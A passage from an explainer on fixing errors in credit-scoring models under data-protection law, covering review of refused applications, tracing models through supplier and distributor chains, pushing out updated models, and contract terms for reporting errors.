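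The lender may also have deleted the refused applications to protect privacy. It can reduce this problem by keeping a small log for a limited time, with the date, contact details, model version, decision and model inputs. The district model's only input is the district. A complex model may need the entire application, so the organisation must then decide whether the chance of a later review justifies keeping so much personal data.

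Another mistake would be to review only the cases of people who complain. The borrower discovered the error because there was a false record to find, but the 900 refused applicants may have no way of discovering it. Errors can also lead to wrong approvals. If the supplier had marked defaults as repaid, the lender might have given people loans they couldn't afford. A review would then have to consider how to help them without suddenly demanding the money back.

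### When supplier, developer and user are different organisations

So far the lender has controlled the database, the model and the decisions. Suppose instead that a software company trains a credit model on data from the supplier and 30 lenders, and sells it through a distributor. The lender then fine-tunes its copy on local loans. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines rectification and erasure in such chains. The title refers to models that others derive from an original with too little transparency for anyone to trace them.

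The German guidance is of limited help here because it explicitly excludes questions that arise when different parties provide the model and its application. It gives the most detailed advice on several of these steps, but only for the easier case where the same party provides both.

The procedure can fail at the first step if a borrower complains to the lender, which has never had the software company's training data and can't search it. Graßhoff and colleagues explain that organisations in a chain typically know only their immediate neighbours, so the lender can ask the distributor but may not know that the supplier exists. The GDPR also doesn't require organisations to collect extra data solely to identify people. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this rule could become a loophole that lets a company refuse a request by saying it can't find the person in its model.

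Tracing forwards, from a dataset to the models trained on it, is no easier. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, when Stanford researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B, nobody could automate the search for them because no software connected the dataset to the models built on it. Better software alone won't remove the reasons the paper gives for companies to keep lineage hidden, which include licence terms, trade secrets and the fear of liability.

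How far an updated model can travel depends on how the company distributed the old one. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| How others use the model | What the law asks of the company that updates it | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As an online service | Update its own copy | The usual difficulties of repair |
| As a file sent to selected recipients | Tell them, unless this is impossible or disproportionate | Sending many gigabytes to each recipient |
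| As a public download | For erasure, take reasonable steps to tell other controllers; no comparable duty for rectification | Nobody knows who has copies |

If a company shared the model only with selected recipients, the CNIL expects it to send them the updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. If the model was a public download, the gap in the law affects the kind of error the supplier made, because the 200 borrowers need rectification. Public models can also have many users to reach. By March 2025, users had downloaded Llama, Meta's family of language models, more than a billion times. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as ordinary software has, but point out that enforcement would be limited.

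Even a delivered update may not repair the lender's model. The lender fine-tuned the old version, so its copy still contains weights that the false defaults influenced. It has to fine-tune the new version from the start and test it again, but it can't do this if it didn't keep its local training data. With models that learn continually, each version depends on all the earlier ones, so a single correction may require changes to a long series of models.

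Graßhoff and colleagues conclude that these technical and organisational problems make it infeasible to enforce either right effectively. Their paper surveys legal and technical work but does not test actual corrections. The conclusion is too strong for a lender that trains a simple model on its own records, though it is much more convincing for a model that anyone can download and modify.

Contracts signed before an error occurs can solve part of the problem. The EDPS advises organisations that buy AI systems to obtain documentation of how the provider collected its data, used them in training and tested the model. The NSA recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate covers only what the supplier knows about, so the supplier could have signed one honestly while sending 200 false defaults.

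A contract should therefore also cover what happens after someone finds an error. The supplier would have to report it within a few days and identify the records. The software company would have to say which versions used them and provide a repaired version, and the lender would have to stop using the old one. Only the lender can then review the refusals, because it alone knows who applied. The lender also needs the right to learn about errors that other customers report, or the same false records may keep affecting its applicants until one of them complains.
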